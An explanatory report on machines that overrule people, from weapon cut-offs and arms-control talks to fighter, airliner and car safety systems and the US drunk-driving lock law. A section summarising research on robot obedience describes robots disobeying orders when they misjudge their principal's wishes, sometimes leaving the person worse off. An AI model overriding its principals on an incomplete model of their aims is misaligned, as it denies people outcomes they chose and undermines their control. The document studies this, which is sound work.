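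People can still use a machine to fulfil a duty, as a hotel owner does by installing a fire alarm, but it is harder to say whether they may rely on it alone. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that features such as a self-deactivation mechanism do not in themselves satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. Instructions that commanders issue before an attack are not enough either, because the duty to cancel continues while the attack is under way. A hard-coded list of protected objects is an instruction of this kind, and engineers may have written it years earlier. If planners could have used a drone to watch the target until impact, the missile's camera would not excuse their failure to do so.

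The ICRC is discussing weapons that select their own targets, not those that merely lock on to a target people have chosen. MinAI, the short list of blocks that Galliott and Scholz propose, would mostly go into the second kind. The ICRC's reasoning still seems to apply to those weapons, since Article 57 covers attacks with any weapon.

A cut-off might also add to attackers' duties. If an ambulance drives into the target area unseen, its presence has not become apparent to anyone. Once the missile sends an operator a picture of the ambulance, she has to act if she still can. The ICRC argues that attackers may sometimes have to choose an autonomous weapon that lets them intervene quickly over one that does not. By the same logic, an army that owned missiles both with and without a reliable cut-off might have to use the safer ones near a hospital.

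People therefore keep the duty to cancel an attack even when a machine does the cancelling. That duty does not require them to be able to reverse every refusal, because the law of war never obliges a commander to attack. An army that gave up the power to reverse refusals would break no rule on targeting, though it might still fail in a duty to its own soldiers.

### Why a change to the cut-off needs a legal review

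Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to conduct legal reviews of new weapons, from the time they begin to study a weapon until they adopt it. A review can keep a weapon out of service or attach conditions to its use.

More than 170 states are party to the protocol and so have this duty, but Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. Others may do so without announcing it. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol but carry out reviews anyway. The American government does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 binds countries outside the protocol.

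A cut-off needs review even though it may seem that it can only make a missile safer. A missile that turns away still has to come down somewhere, and the people who reviewed the original design never considered who might be there. Software changes can matter just as much. If an engineer raises the confidence required to abort from 20 to 50 per cent, the missile will look identical but will strike some clinics that it would previously have spared.

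According to the ICRC, states must review a weapon again if a modification alters its function or affects its effects. Under the GGE's weaker draft, states only "should" review changes with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. An army could decide that a new threshold had no significant impact. It would be safer to require a review whenever someone changes what triggers the cut-off, what the weapon then does, whether a user can reverse it, or who controls the rule. Repairs that change none of these could skip it.

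Buchan says that a standing committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser can carry out a review, as long as the reviewer has the necessary legal expertise and understands the technology well. A commander would struggle to meet that standard for an update to a neural network, because even the network's developers cannot always explain its output. Buchan also thinks reviews should help commanders understand how to use a weapon lawfully. For a cut-off, reviewers might tell them that it cannot detect emblems at night, so that nobody relies on it then.

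### American policy and the treaty talks

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons (2023), requires measures that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will stay within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including guided missiles whose targets people have chosen.

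The department's 2012 version had only a time limit. Scharre (2023), a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, points out that the newer directive adds the limit on area but replaces "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which he considers a softer requirement. The newer directive also requires a weapon to "obtain" an operator's input before continuing, where the 2012 version required it to "seek" that input, a small change he may not have had in mind. On a strict reading, a weapon that requests instructions and receives none now has to stop.

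This automatic cut-off enforces the commander's own limits. A drone that stops hunting after two hours because its commander set that limit is following his orders, whereas a MinAI missile would refuse an order he meant to give. Commanders could reconcile the two approaches by adopting the list of protected objects as one of their limits. The directive would then allow the missile either to abort or to ask for instructions.

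In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) regard the 2012 termination clause as a form of direct human control. They also quote an American delegation's warning that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises little, if any, judgement. The delegation added that "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation". On that view, a rule that people wrote carefully in advance might reflect more judgement than a rushed decision to override it.

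The treaty talks have focused on how people can stop a weapon. The GGE's draft would have states ensure that they can deactivate autonomous weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons can deactivate or destroy themselves. That wording would let a state rely on an automatic mechanism instead of an off switch. The ICRC wants users to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene wherever feasible, with an automatic mechanism as the fallback. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the draft's requirement for human judgement and control, and to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Neither the December draft nor the ICRC's proposals have a rule on reversing an automatic refusal.

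The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript, but had not agreed on what human control requires. In another transcript, Türkiye said for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

The report then went to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. About 100 countries had supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press'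 *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Existing law applies in the meantime, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes. Until at least 2028, therefore, armies will probably decide for themselves who may reverse a weapon's refusal.

### Four ways to settle a refusal

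An army could choose among these arrangements:

- The refusal is final, and nobody can reverse it during the attack.
- The weapon holds fire, but one operator can reverse the refusal.
- The weapon holds fire until two people agree to reverse the refusal.
- The weapon warns the operator and carries on unless she stops it.

The invented air campaign described earlier gives a way to compare them. In 10,000 strikes, the missiles raised 45 correct alarms and 199 false ones, and raised no alarm for five protected objects. Suppose that an operator judges an alarm correctly 90 per cent of the time, and that two operators make mistakes independently.

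| Arrangement | Wrongful strikes if people answer | Lawful strikes blocked if people answer | Wrongful strikes if nobody can answer | Lawful strikes blocked if nobody can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final refusal | 5 | 199 | 5 | 199 |
| One person can reverse | about 10 | 20 | 5 | 199 |
| Two people must agree | 5 | 38 | 5 | 199 |
| Warning only | about 10 | 20 | 50 | 0 |

Two-person reversal does surprisingly well. Compared with making the weapon's refusal final, it would allow 161 more lawful strikes and add about one wrongful strike in every two campaigns. Letting one person reverse a refusal would allow another 18 lawful strikes but add about four more wrongful ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrongful strike is less than about 4.4 times as bad as a false abort.

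The result depends heavily on the two people judging independently. If the second always agrees with the first, the figures are the same as for one person. Operators might also stop checking alarms properly, since four out of five are false. An operator who reversed every refusal by reflex would bring wrongful strikes back to 50, the same number as with no cut-off.

A warning and a reversible refusal give the same figures when people answer every alarm, but differ when nobody answers, which may be common in war. The missile in the earlier example had eight seconds between detecting an emblem and impact. In that time it would have to send a picture, and the operator would have to understand it and reply. Two people could hardly manage this, especially if they had to tick off each violation, as in Arkin's ethical governor, the software that checks a robot's proposed attacks. For a fast missile,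 a reversible refusal is therefore final in practice, whereas a warning would often arrive too late to help. A circling gunship can hold fire for a minute, so any of the four arrangements could work.

Losing the radio link, like running out of time, prevents a person from intervening, but an enemy can cause it deliberately. The 2012 directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An enemy who painted a red cross on a rocket launcher and jammed the surrounding area would prevent the operator from reversing a missile's refusal to strike it. If the missile only gave warnings, the same jamming would leave a real hospital unprotected. A soldier needs no radio to override a locked rifle himself, but he may need one if the override requires a second person.

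The figures in the table don't apply to a malicious operator, who can recognise the hospital and wants to hit it. Neither a warning nor a refusal he can reverse alone will stop him. A final refusal will, unless he has another weapon, has already recorded the hospital's emblem as expected, or disables the sensor. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the American directive calls for anti-tamper mechanisms against interference by adversaries or others. A cut-off would need similar protection from its own users.

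Two-person reversal stops a malicious operator only if the second person is willing to refuse. Arkin and colleagues would ideally give the second authorisation to the operator's immediate superior. This protects against a rogue operator, but it fails if the superior gave the criminal order. A legal adviser from outside the unit would be better. Article 82 of the protocol already requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, though it does not require states to give the advisers a veto.

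No arrangement is best for every weapon. For planned attacks on fixed targets, where a delay does little harm, the weapon should hold fire until two people agree to the strike, and abort if they cannot be reached. The refusal could be final when a weapon can verify a protective emblem electronically, since false aborts would be rare. For a strike that a platoon needs within minutes, one person should be able to reverse the refusal, and an army might reasonably prefer only a warning. The army should choose between these two options before the mission, because a commander under fire has a strong motive to believe that a protective emblem is something else.

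### Would a logged warning help prosecutors?

Prosecutors who accuse a commander of attacking a hospital generally have to show that the commander knew it was a hospital. The American military's inquiry into the Kunduz attack found no intention to hit a protected site. If the gunship had displayed a warning that its guns were aimed at a registered hospital, and the crew had overridden the warning, investigators would have had much stronger evidence about what the crew knew.

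The warning would not prove that the commander believed it. In the invented campaign only 18 per cent of alarms were right, so he could honestly say that he expected this one to be false, especially if the last twenty had been. The log would prove that he had a reason to check. That could be enough for a court that accepts recklessness, as international judges sometimes have, but not for one that requires actual knowledge.

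He might still have broken the law without committing a crime. The protocol requires attackers to presume that a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, is civilian if there is doubt. A commander who overrode a warning without looking at the picture would find it hard to show that he had done so.

A useful log would therefore record the warning, the override, the picture on the screen, how long the commander had to look at it, what else he checked, and his reason for going ahead. Investigators can test a reason such as "drone crew confirms awning". The log could also protect an innocent commander by showing that the weapon never warned him or that the picture did look like an awning.

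Investigators also need access to the log. The GGE's draft requires states to have effective "internal mechanisms" for investigating possible violations, which leaves an army examining its own records. A commander who controls the only copy of the log could delete it. Automatically sending a copy to a military prosecutor would help, and sending one to an outside body would help more, though few armies would want to share images from their weapons.

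Even a log that works perfectly has a drawback. Like the officials who set the threshold for aborting, a commander who fears a trial has a personal reason to err towards not firing, and so to accept every refusal. A refusal that he could legally reverse might then become final in practice, putting soldiers who needed the strike at risk.

### When disobedience serves the person better

The case for letting a machine refuse an honest commander is that people sometimes order things they would not want if they saw the situation clearly. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this idea mathematically.

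In the model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions. Each action has features, and its value is the sum of those features, weighted by how much the person cares about each. The person knows the weights and is more likely to order better actions, but sometimes orders a poor one. The robot has to infer the weights from the orders. It can then obey, or do something else that it expects the person to value more.

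Milli and colleagues measure the benefit of disobedience as the *autonomy advantage*, written Δ:

Δ = expected value of the robot's action − expected value of the ordered action

A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero. If a robot's model is correct and it makes the best use of the orders it has seen, Δ can never be negative, because the robot can always take the ordered action and departs from it only when it expects something better. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot would obey every order only if the person never made a mistake. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, though the robot also takes longer to learn what the person wants.

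This changes if the robot's model omits something the person cares about. Milli and colleagues simulated robots choosing among ten actions, leaving relevant features out of some robots' models and adding irrelevant ones to others. The robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and could leave the person worse off than a robot that simply obeyed. The robots with extra features were more obedient and still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

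A missile that aborts near an awning is in much the same position as a robot with a missing feature. It can detect something that looks like an emblem, but it has no information about the platoon that is about to be overrun. It therefore treats the order as a mistake, when the commander is acting on important information it lacks. This supports letting people reverse a refusal when they are likely to have such information. However, MinAI does not infer anyone's wishes, so the theorems do not apply to it directly.

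Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model of the person's wishes is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often it would have chosen the same action using its own estimate of those wishes, based on a single order. If its model includes the right features, the actions should nearly always match. If they often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. In their simulations, this improved the performance of robots with missing features and did not worsen that of the others.

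An army could run the cut-off software silently during exercises and ordinary missions, since it could not let a missile strike ten hospitals to find out whether the software was right. It could record every strike the software would have refused and ask the planners about each one. If they could usually give a good reason that the software had missed, the army should not let it refuse strikes yet.

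Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. That advice depends on their assumption that the robot and the person want the same thing. A robot that correctly learned the wishes of a commander who wanted to kill patients would help him do it more efficiently. To stop him, the weapon has to follow a rule he did not choose and cannot change, so somebody else has to control that rule.

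### Refusals that the supplier controls

The company that supplies the software could have the last word. It can limit what an army does in several ways, which have very different effects during an operation. A contract can forbid certain uses but cannot physically prevent them. Software can refuse certain requests, which makes it a cut-off if the army cannot change it. If the software runs on the company's own computers, the company may also be able to withdraw it.

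In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, had a public dispute over the company's limits on military use. The practical question for commanders is whether a supplier's limits could leave them without a tool they were relying on. An army that plans a rescue around software needs to know beforehand what the software will refuse to do and whether anyone outside the army can switch it off.

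The one real advantage of supplier control is that a company in another country might still say no if a government decides to bomb hospitals. All the arrangements described so far depend on the army wanting to keep the cut-off. The government can order its own engineers to remove it, and requiring a second authorisation from a general or a military lawyer may offer little protection.

But a company is a poor judge of a particular strike. Its engineers would probably have even less information about the platoon than the missile, and they would have commercial and political interests. In its draft, the GGE asks states to operate autonomous weapons under a "responsible chain of command and control". An engineer in a company office who blocked an attack would be exercising human control, but from outside that chain. The victims of a false abort would also struggle to find out who had made the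 decision.

Live control by a supplier also conflicts with Article 36. Reviewers have to predict how a weapon will behave, and they cannot do that if a company can change what the weapon refuses to do at any time. Buchan notes that reviewers may need to consult the private companies that develop new weapons. They could ask for a complete list of what the software refuses to do and approve that version of the software. Any later change to the list would require a new review.

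Under this arrangement, the company could insist on certain refusals or decline to sell, but only before delivery. During an operation, only people in the chain of command could reverse a refusal, and the company could neither add one nor switch the software off. This would protect soldiers from a sudden veto by an outsider. It would also mean that a company that learned its software was guiding missiles into hospitals could refuse to sell any more but could not stop the missiles it had already delivered.

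## When do cars and aircraft already overrule their drivers and pilots?

Pilots and drivers have far more experience with machines that overrule them than soldiers do. Some American fighters can pull themselves out of a dive, Airbus airliners limit how steeply their pilots can bank, and millions of cars can brake when the driver does not. Engineers let the person override some of these systems but not others, and accident records show some of the results. Americans are also fiercely debating a cut-off that would stop drunk people from driving, though no carmaker sells one yet.

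### A fighter that pulls itself out of a dive

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the system, which entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and on the F-35 about five years later. By the Air Force's count, crashes in which the pilot flew a working aircraft into the ground accounted for about a quarter of F-16 losses but three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. Some of these pilots were disoriented or concentrating on a target, and others had passed out in hard turns that drained blood from their brains.

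The system works roughly like this:

1. It compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the height of the ground.
2. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery at that moment, by rolling upright and pulling up at about 5 g (five times the normal force of gravity).
3. As long as that path clears the ground by a safety margin, it does nothing.
4. When the path touches the margin, it flies the recovery itself.
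5. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, usually within seconds, it returns control to the pilot.

A simple minimum height would not do the same job. If an aircraft dives at speed *v* and angle *θ*, and pulls up at *n* times the force of gravity *g*, the height it loses before levelling out is about:

*v*² × (1 − cos *θ*) / ((*n* − 1) × *g*)

An aircraft pulling up at 5 g loses about 820 metres of height from a 50-degree dive at 300 metres per second, but only about 210 metres from a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second. If the computer ended every dive at 820 metres, it would ruin ordinary bombing runs. If it always waited until 210 metres, it would act too late to save the pilot in the steeper dive.

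The designers ranked their aims as "do no harm", "do not impede" and "avoid collisions", in that order. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots would turn off a system they found a nuisance, and it could not protect them once it was off. Test flights suggested that alert pilots seldom pull up later than about a second and a half before it would be too late. A system that waits until then will rarely interfere with a pilot who is aware of the ground.

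The pilot can cancel a recovery by holding down a paddle switch on the control stick. This works well for a conscious pilot who can see the ground, because he keeps control, and the recovery still goes ahead if he is unconscious and cannot hold the switch. It works less well for a disoriented pilot, who may be sure that he is climbing and cancel a recovery that would have saved him.

In 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived faster than the speed of sound while his instructor radioed him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it up, and the student regained consciousness and landed safely. By the early 2020s Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving about a dozen pilots, and the total is presumably higher now. The evidence is better than for most safety devices, despite the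 small number of cases, because the flight recorder shows where the aircraft was heading and whether the pilot was responding.

Auto-GCAS can do more than block a pilot's action, since it starts a manoeuvre that nobody ordered. It is still easier to accept than a missile that aborts a strike its commander ordered. Hardly any pilot wants to hit a mountain, so the intervention nearly always serves the pilot's own aim, whereas a commander may have a good reason to attack something that looks like a hospital.

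### Limits on an airliner's pilot

Airbus and Boeing disagree about how much authority a pilot should have when an airliner nears the limits of safe flight. On Airbus models since the A320, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, exceeding 2.5 g with the flaps up, or stalling the aircraft. Boeing's 777 and 787 also have computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, but near a limit these make the controls harder to move, and a pilot who applies enough force can still exceed the limit.

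If an Airbus pilot suddenly sees another aircraft ahead, she can pull the stick all the way back at once without worrying about stalling or overloading the wings. A Boeing pilot has to judge how hard to pull, but she could bend the airframe if that were the only way to avoid a collision. After a US Airways Airbus landed on the Hudson River in 2009, American accident investigators found that its protections had let the captain pull fully back without risking a stall. Emergencies in which exceeding the limits would have saved an Airbus are harder to find, though they must be possible.

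False data can make these protections dangerous. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending bursts of wrong readings. Some were false values for the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, which made it look as though the aircraft was about to stall. The flight computers pushed the nose down hard. The captain pulled back on his stick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. People without seat belts hit the ceiling, and a few minutes later the aircraft pitched down again. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously, before the crew landed at an airfield in Western Australia.

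Airbus had designed the software to handle wrong readings. When it detected a sudden spike, it ignored the new value and used the last good one for 1.2 seconds. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that a false value could get through if a second spike was present just as this period ended. The crew had seconds to understand a problem they had never met in training. Investigators knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340, and Airbus rewrote the software.

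Certain failures make an Airbus's computers drop to simpler modes with fewer protections. Pilots can force this by switching off the right units, but they first have to work out which units are wrong. A Boeing 777 pilot can resist a false limit immediately by using more force on the controls. Boeing departed from this approach with MCAS, the 737 MAX software behind two fatal crashes.

Accident statistics don't show which approach is better. Airbus reports far fewer fatal losses of control in the newest generation of airliners than in the one before, but it includes Boeing's 777 and 787 in that generation. Both ways of limiting pilots seem much safer than having no limits, and crashes are now too rare to show a small difference between them.

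### Cars that brake by themselves

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses a camera, radar or both to track what is ahead of a car. The software divides the distance by the closing speed to find the time left before a collision, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does too little. Drivers can usually cancel the braking by steering sharply or pressing the accelerator.

Choosing when to override is harder in a car than in a fighter jet. At 30 metres per second, or about 67 miles per hour, a car with good brakes on a dry road needs about 56 metres to stop, but a driver who swerves two metres can miss an obstacle only about 27 metres away. If the car waited to brake until the driver could no longer avoid the obstacle, as Auto-GCAS waits for a pilot, it could only soften the crash. If it brakes early enough to stop, it will sometimes interrupt a driver who was about to change lanes.

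Even so, AEB prevents a lot of crashes. A 2025 study of 98 million vehicles, by a partnership of carmakers and the American government, compared crash records for cars with and without it. Cars with AEB ran into the vehicle in front 46 per cent less often among models from 2015 to 2017, and 52 per cent less often among models from 2021 to 2023, so the technology seems to be improving. The reduction in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists was only about 9 per cent.

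Some cars also brake when nothing is in the way. In 2024 NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, widened an investigation to nearly 3 million Hondas after owners reported sudden braking on clear roads, including cases that led to crashes and injuries. Such complaints are evidence of a problem but can't establish how common it is, because many drivers never report a brief false stop and others may report one when the car braked for a real hazard they missed. In October 2021 Tesla recalled more than 11,000 cars because a software update sent remotely had introduced false collision warnings and unexpected braking.

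FMVSS 127, a federal standard that NHTSA issued in 2024, makes automatic emergency braking (AEB) compulsory. Cars must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour, and must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives a year. The standard also includes two tests for false braking, in which the car drives over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars. A car that passes both tests could still brake unnecessarily for a shadow or a bridge.

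The carmakers' trade association sued to overturn the standard in January 2025. The requirement still stood in mid-2026, when Modern Tire Dealer's *ADAS Bill Advances to House Floor* said it would apply to all new cars and light trucks in 2029. In May 2026, Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, welcomed a bill that would extend AEB protections to cyclists and motorcyclists. AEB has caused far less political anger than the proposed lock for drunk drivers, although it brakes a moving car and sometimes makes mistakes.

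### What Section 24220 requires

In January 2019, a driver with almost four times the legal blood alcohol limit killed the Abbas family, a Michigan couple and their three children, in Kentucky. Burke, reporting for The Detroit News, credits Representative Debbie Dingell with pushing for the law that followed, which Congress included in the 2021 infrastructure act as Section 24220. Supporters call it the HALT Drunk Driving Act, after the family.

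The section requires NHTSA to write a safety standard for new passenger vehicles. Carmakers could comply by fitting technology to "passively monitor the performance of a driver" and identify whether that driver "may be impaired", technology to "passively and accurately detect" whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or over the legal limit, or both. If the technology detects either condition, the car must "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation".

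A laboratory can check the trigger in the second option, whereas "may be impaired" could cover a great deal. The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* lists regulators' choices as sensors that sample the air in the car, fingertip readers, and scanners that track eye or head movements. A scanner might also detect a driver who has taken drugs or is falling asleep, which makes it more useful than an alcohol sensor but more likely to stop someone who has drunk nothing.

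NHTSA interprets "passive" to mean that the system works without the driver doing anything. That rules out the breath-test locks that courts order for convicted drunk drivers. It also makes the engineering harder, because a sensor has to distinguish the driver's breath from the passengers'.

Congress wanted a final rule by 15 November 2024 but allowed an extension of up to three years. NHTSA asked the public for information in January 2024 and received more than 3,000 distinct comments. In February 2026 it told Congress that it had found nothing on the market that was both accurate and passive, and gave no date for a rule.

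One of its reasons is circular. American safety standards must be objective enough for a manufacturer to know with certainty whether a vehicle will pass. NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but it also needs to study how the inside of a real car affects the sensors, and no production car has them. Carmakers have little reason to install an expensive sensor before they know what test it must pass. Safety ratings from NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, might give them a reason. NHTSA is considering whether to list cars that have the technology, and IIHS plans to include such features in the criteria for one of its top awards by 2030.

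### Refusing to start and stopping on the road

NHTSA says that if a sensor detects alcohol before the car moves, preventing or limiting its movement is likely to work. If the sensor detects alcohol once the car is moving, NHTSA warns that stopping the car in its lane "may lead to significant unintended consequences". Another vehicle could hit a car stopped on a motorway at night, and both drivers could be killed.

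Of the law's two options, only a breath or touch sensor can check the driver before the car moves. Software that looks for swerving can detect impairment only once the driver is on the road, when stopping the car is dangerous. But checking only at the start can miss someone who finishes several drinks and walks straight to the car. Because the body takes time to absorb alcohol, that driver may be under the limit when the engine starts and over it 20 minutes later.

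The word "limit" gives regulators several options. A moving car could warn the driver, cap its speed or block a restart after the next stop. NHTSA is studying new dashboard warnings, which would be the mildest response but would let a driver whose judgement is probably poor decide whether to keep driving.

### Deaths prevented and drivers locked out

The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) cites an IIHS estimate that the law will save more than 10,000 lives a year when fully implemented. NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes where at least one driver was at or over the alcohol limit. To save 10,000 lives a year, the technology would have to prevent about four in five of those deaths, so it would need to work well and be in nearly every car.

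Supporters told The Independent that they did not expect NHTSA to decide before 2027, and carmakers would then have two or three years to comply. Americans buy roughly 16 million new cars and light trucks a year and have about 290 million on the road, so replacing them all takes around 18 years. Even if NHTSA issued a rule in 2027, the full benefit would probably not arrive until the late 2040s. The delay matters just as much to supporters, since each year without a rule postpones that benefit by a year.

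MADD and NHTSA could both be right about whether the technology exists, though they seem to contradict each other. MADD's fact sheet *HALT Drunk Driving Law* says it "already exists today" and lists suppliers, including Smart Eye, which expects its system in two Japanese models in 2028. Suppliers have built systems that detect signs of alcohol, but nobody has independently confirmed that one is accurate enough to lock people out of their cars. Announcements from companies that want to sell the sensors are weak evidence of that accuracy.

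Opponents worry most about wrongful lock-outs. Representative Keith Self asked people to imagine a woman fleeing an attacker whose car won't start, or an injured farmer whose truck wrongly detects that he is drunk, according to the Dallas Observer. Representative Thomas Massie described a mother whose car shuts down after she swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet. The carmakers' association told regulators that a false alarm on one trip in 10,000 could stop thousands of sober drivers a day. Based on NHTSA's trip figures, it would stop about 62,000 a day if every car had the device.

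These examples call for different remedies. Massie's depends on software that judges driving and then stops a moving car, so a rule that allowed only a check before starting would prevent it. Self's examples could still happen under that rule, though regulators could reduce the danger by letting the driver start the car once in an emergency, perhaps at limited speed. Some drunk drivers would use that override to get home.

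Blaze Media's *A federal 'kill switch' for your car is coming* (2026), an opinion article, complains that the law requires no appeal, no time limit on a lock-out and no human review. This is a fair criticism of the law as it stands, but NHTSA has not yet proposed a rule, and the rule could require a second test after a few minutes or a phone line for drivers. A court-style appeal wouldn't help someone who needs to leave now, but it could help a driver whose car keeps misjudging a medical condition.

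Supporters compare the technology to seat belts and airbags, but the airbag comparison is weak because an airbag never stops anyone from going anywhere. AEB is a closer comparison, though a false stop from AEB is over in seconds, while a false lock-out could leave someone in a car park all night. One supporter, Chris Swonger, who heads the main trade body for American distillers, told The Independent that there was "no switch", no government control and no sharing of data. His industry has its own reasons to prefer a device in the car to tighter rules on drink.

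MADD points out that the law does not authorise anyone to shut down a car remotely, track it or share data about its driver. This answers the claim that Congress has ordered a government "kill switch", which Jalopnik's *Congress Votes Not To Repeal Mandatory Kill Switch* also calls untrue. But the law's definition of the technology does not forbid remote shutdown, tracking or data sharing either. Jalopnik notes that some carmakers have sold customers' data to third parties, and asks who would own and store the sensor data. MADD says it rejects any technology that gives the government access and is willing to work on stronger protections. Writing those protections into the law would be more convincing than pointing out that the law does not authorise these uses.

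Some opponents mainly fear what might come next. Representative Scott Perry argued that if a car can shut itself down because it judges the driver drunk, letting the government do so remotely would be no great technological leap. He has a point about the technology. MADD's fact sheet promotes a version that carmakers could add to existing driver cameras through an over-the-air update, for as little as a few dollars a car. A later update could change what triggers the lock just as easily. A breath sensor, which the fact sheet prices at $150 to $200 at first, would be harder to put to another use. Taking the further step would be a political decision, and Perry offered no evidence that anyone would take it.

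### A year of votes

Opponents tried to stop the law at least four times in 2026. In January, Massie proposed blocking the money for writing the rule, but the House of Representatives rejected his proposal by 268 to 164, with members of both parties in the majority. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Examining Legislative Options to Strengthen Motor Vehicle Safety* (2026) lists competing bills scheduled for a House subcommittee hearing that month, including one to repeal the law and one called the DRIVE to HALT Drunk Driving Act. The Independent reported that another proposal would offer a $45 million prize for the first system ready for consumers.

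In April, Roy's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* proposed a one-sentence repeal of Section 24220. MADD (2026) said the proposal was tied to a bill on foreign intelligence surveillance. The section was still law in May, when Perry tried to remove it through a highway bill. He lost in the House transportation committee but said he would try again on the floor, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Live Coverage of the T&I Mark-up of BUILD America 250*.

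The opponents won their first vote in June, when the House Appropriations Committee agreed by 33 to 26 to deny money for the rule (Moran, *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*, 2026). The amendment, sponsored by two Republicans and a Democrat, says the transport secretary "may study" the technology, so the secretary would no longer have to write a rule. The committee then approved the whole transport spending bill by 34 to 27 (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'*, 2026).

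A committee vote does not change the law, and by late October the full House had passed only three of its 12 spending bills, none of them for transport, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). A stopgap funded the government until 11 December. The highway bill never reached a full House vote either, and Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* predicted that Congress would extend the existing programmes and leave the dispute to the next Congress.

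That successor will have a Democratic majority in the House from January 2027. Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) reports that Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the transportation committee, does not intend to restart the highway bill from scratch. Most House Democrats backed the drunk-driving law in January, so repeal looks less likely than it did in June, but opponents could still attach the funding block to a larger spending package.

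NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule in late October, according to Fix's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026). So in early December 2026, the law remained in force, but no American car had to comply with it. Social media posts had convinced enough drivers that cars did have to comply that Consumer Reports published *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027*.

### What makes people accept being overruled

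The systems already in use differ from the proposed lock mainly in how long they keep control and how easily the person can take it back.

| System | What sets it off | What it does | How the person regains control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GCAS | The last safe moment to pull up | Flies a recovery lasting seconds | Holds down a switch |
| Airbus limits | A command that would exceed a limit | Keeps the aircraft within the limit | No ordinary way; the crew can switch off computers |
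| Boeing 777 and 787 limits | A command that would exceed a limit | Makes the controls push back | Uses more force |
| AEB | An imminent collision | Brakes, usually for a few seconds | Usually steers or accelerates |
| Section 24220 lock | Alcohol over the limit, or signs of impairment | Prevents or limits driving | Not yet decided |

The best study of acceptance is *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho and colleagues, 2017), based on interviews with F-16 pilots during the system's early years in service. Most of the pilots trusted the system, and news of pilots it had saved increased that trust. They kept a healthy scepticism and tended to blame hardware when something went wrong. The study also found that some pilots might use the display symbol that shows when the system is close to taking over to judge how low they could fly. If this encouraged them to fly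 closer to the ground, the system would lose some of its safety benefit.

Fighter pilots are unusual because they train constantly and know colleagues the system has saved. For ordinary drivers, the systems they switch off are better evidence than their answers in interviews. IIHS researchers inspected nearly 1,000 cars brought to dealers for servicing. Front crash prevention, which includes AEB, was on in 93 per cent of the cars that had it, but systems that warn or steer when a car drifts out of its lane were on in only 51 per cent. The most likely reason is that lane systems act much more often, including when the driver has crossed the line on purpose. The comparison is imperfect because some cars make one system easier to turn off than the other.

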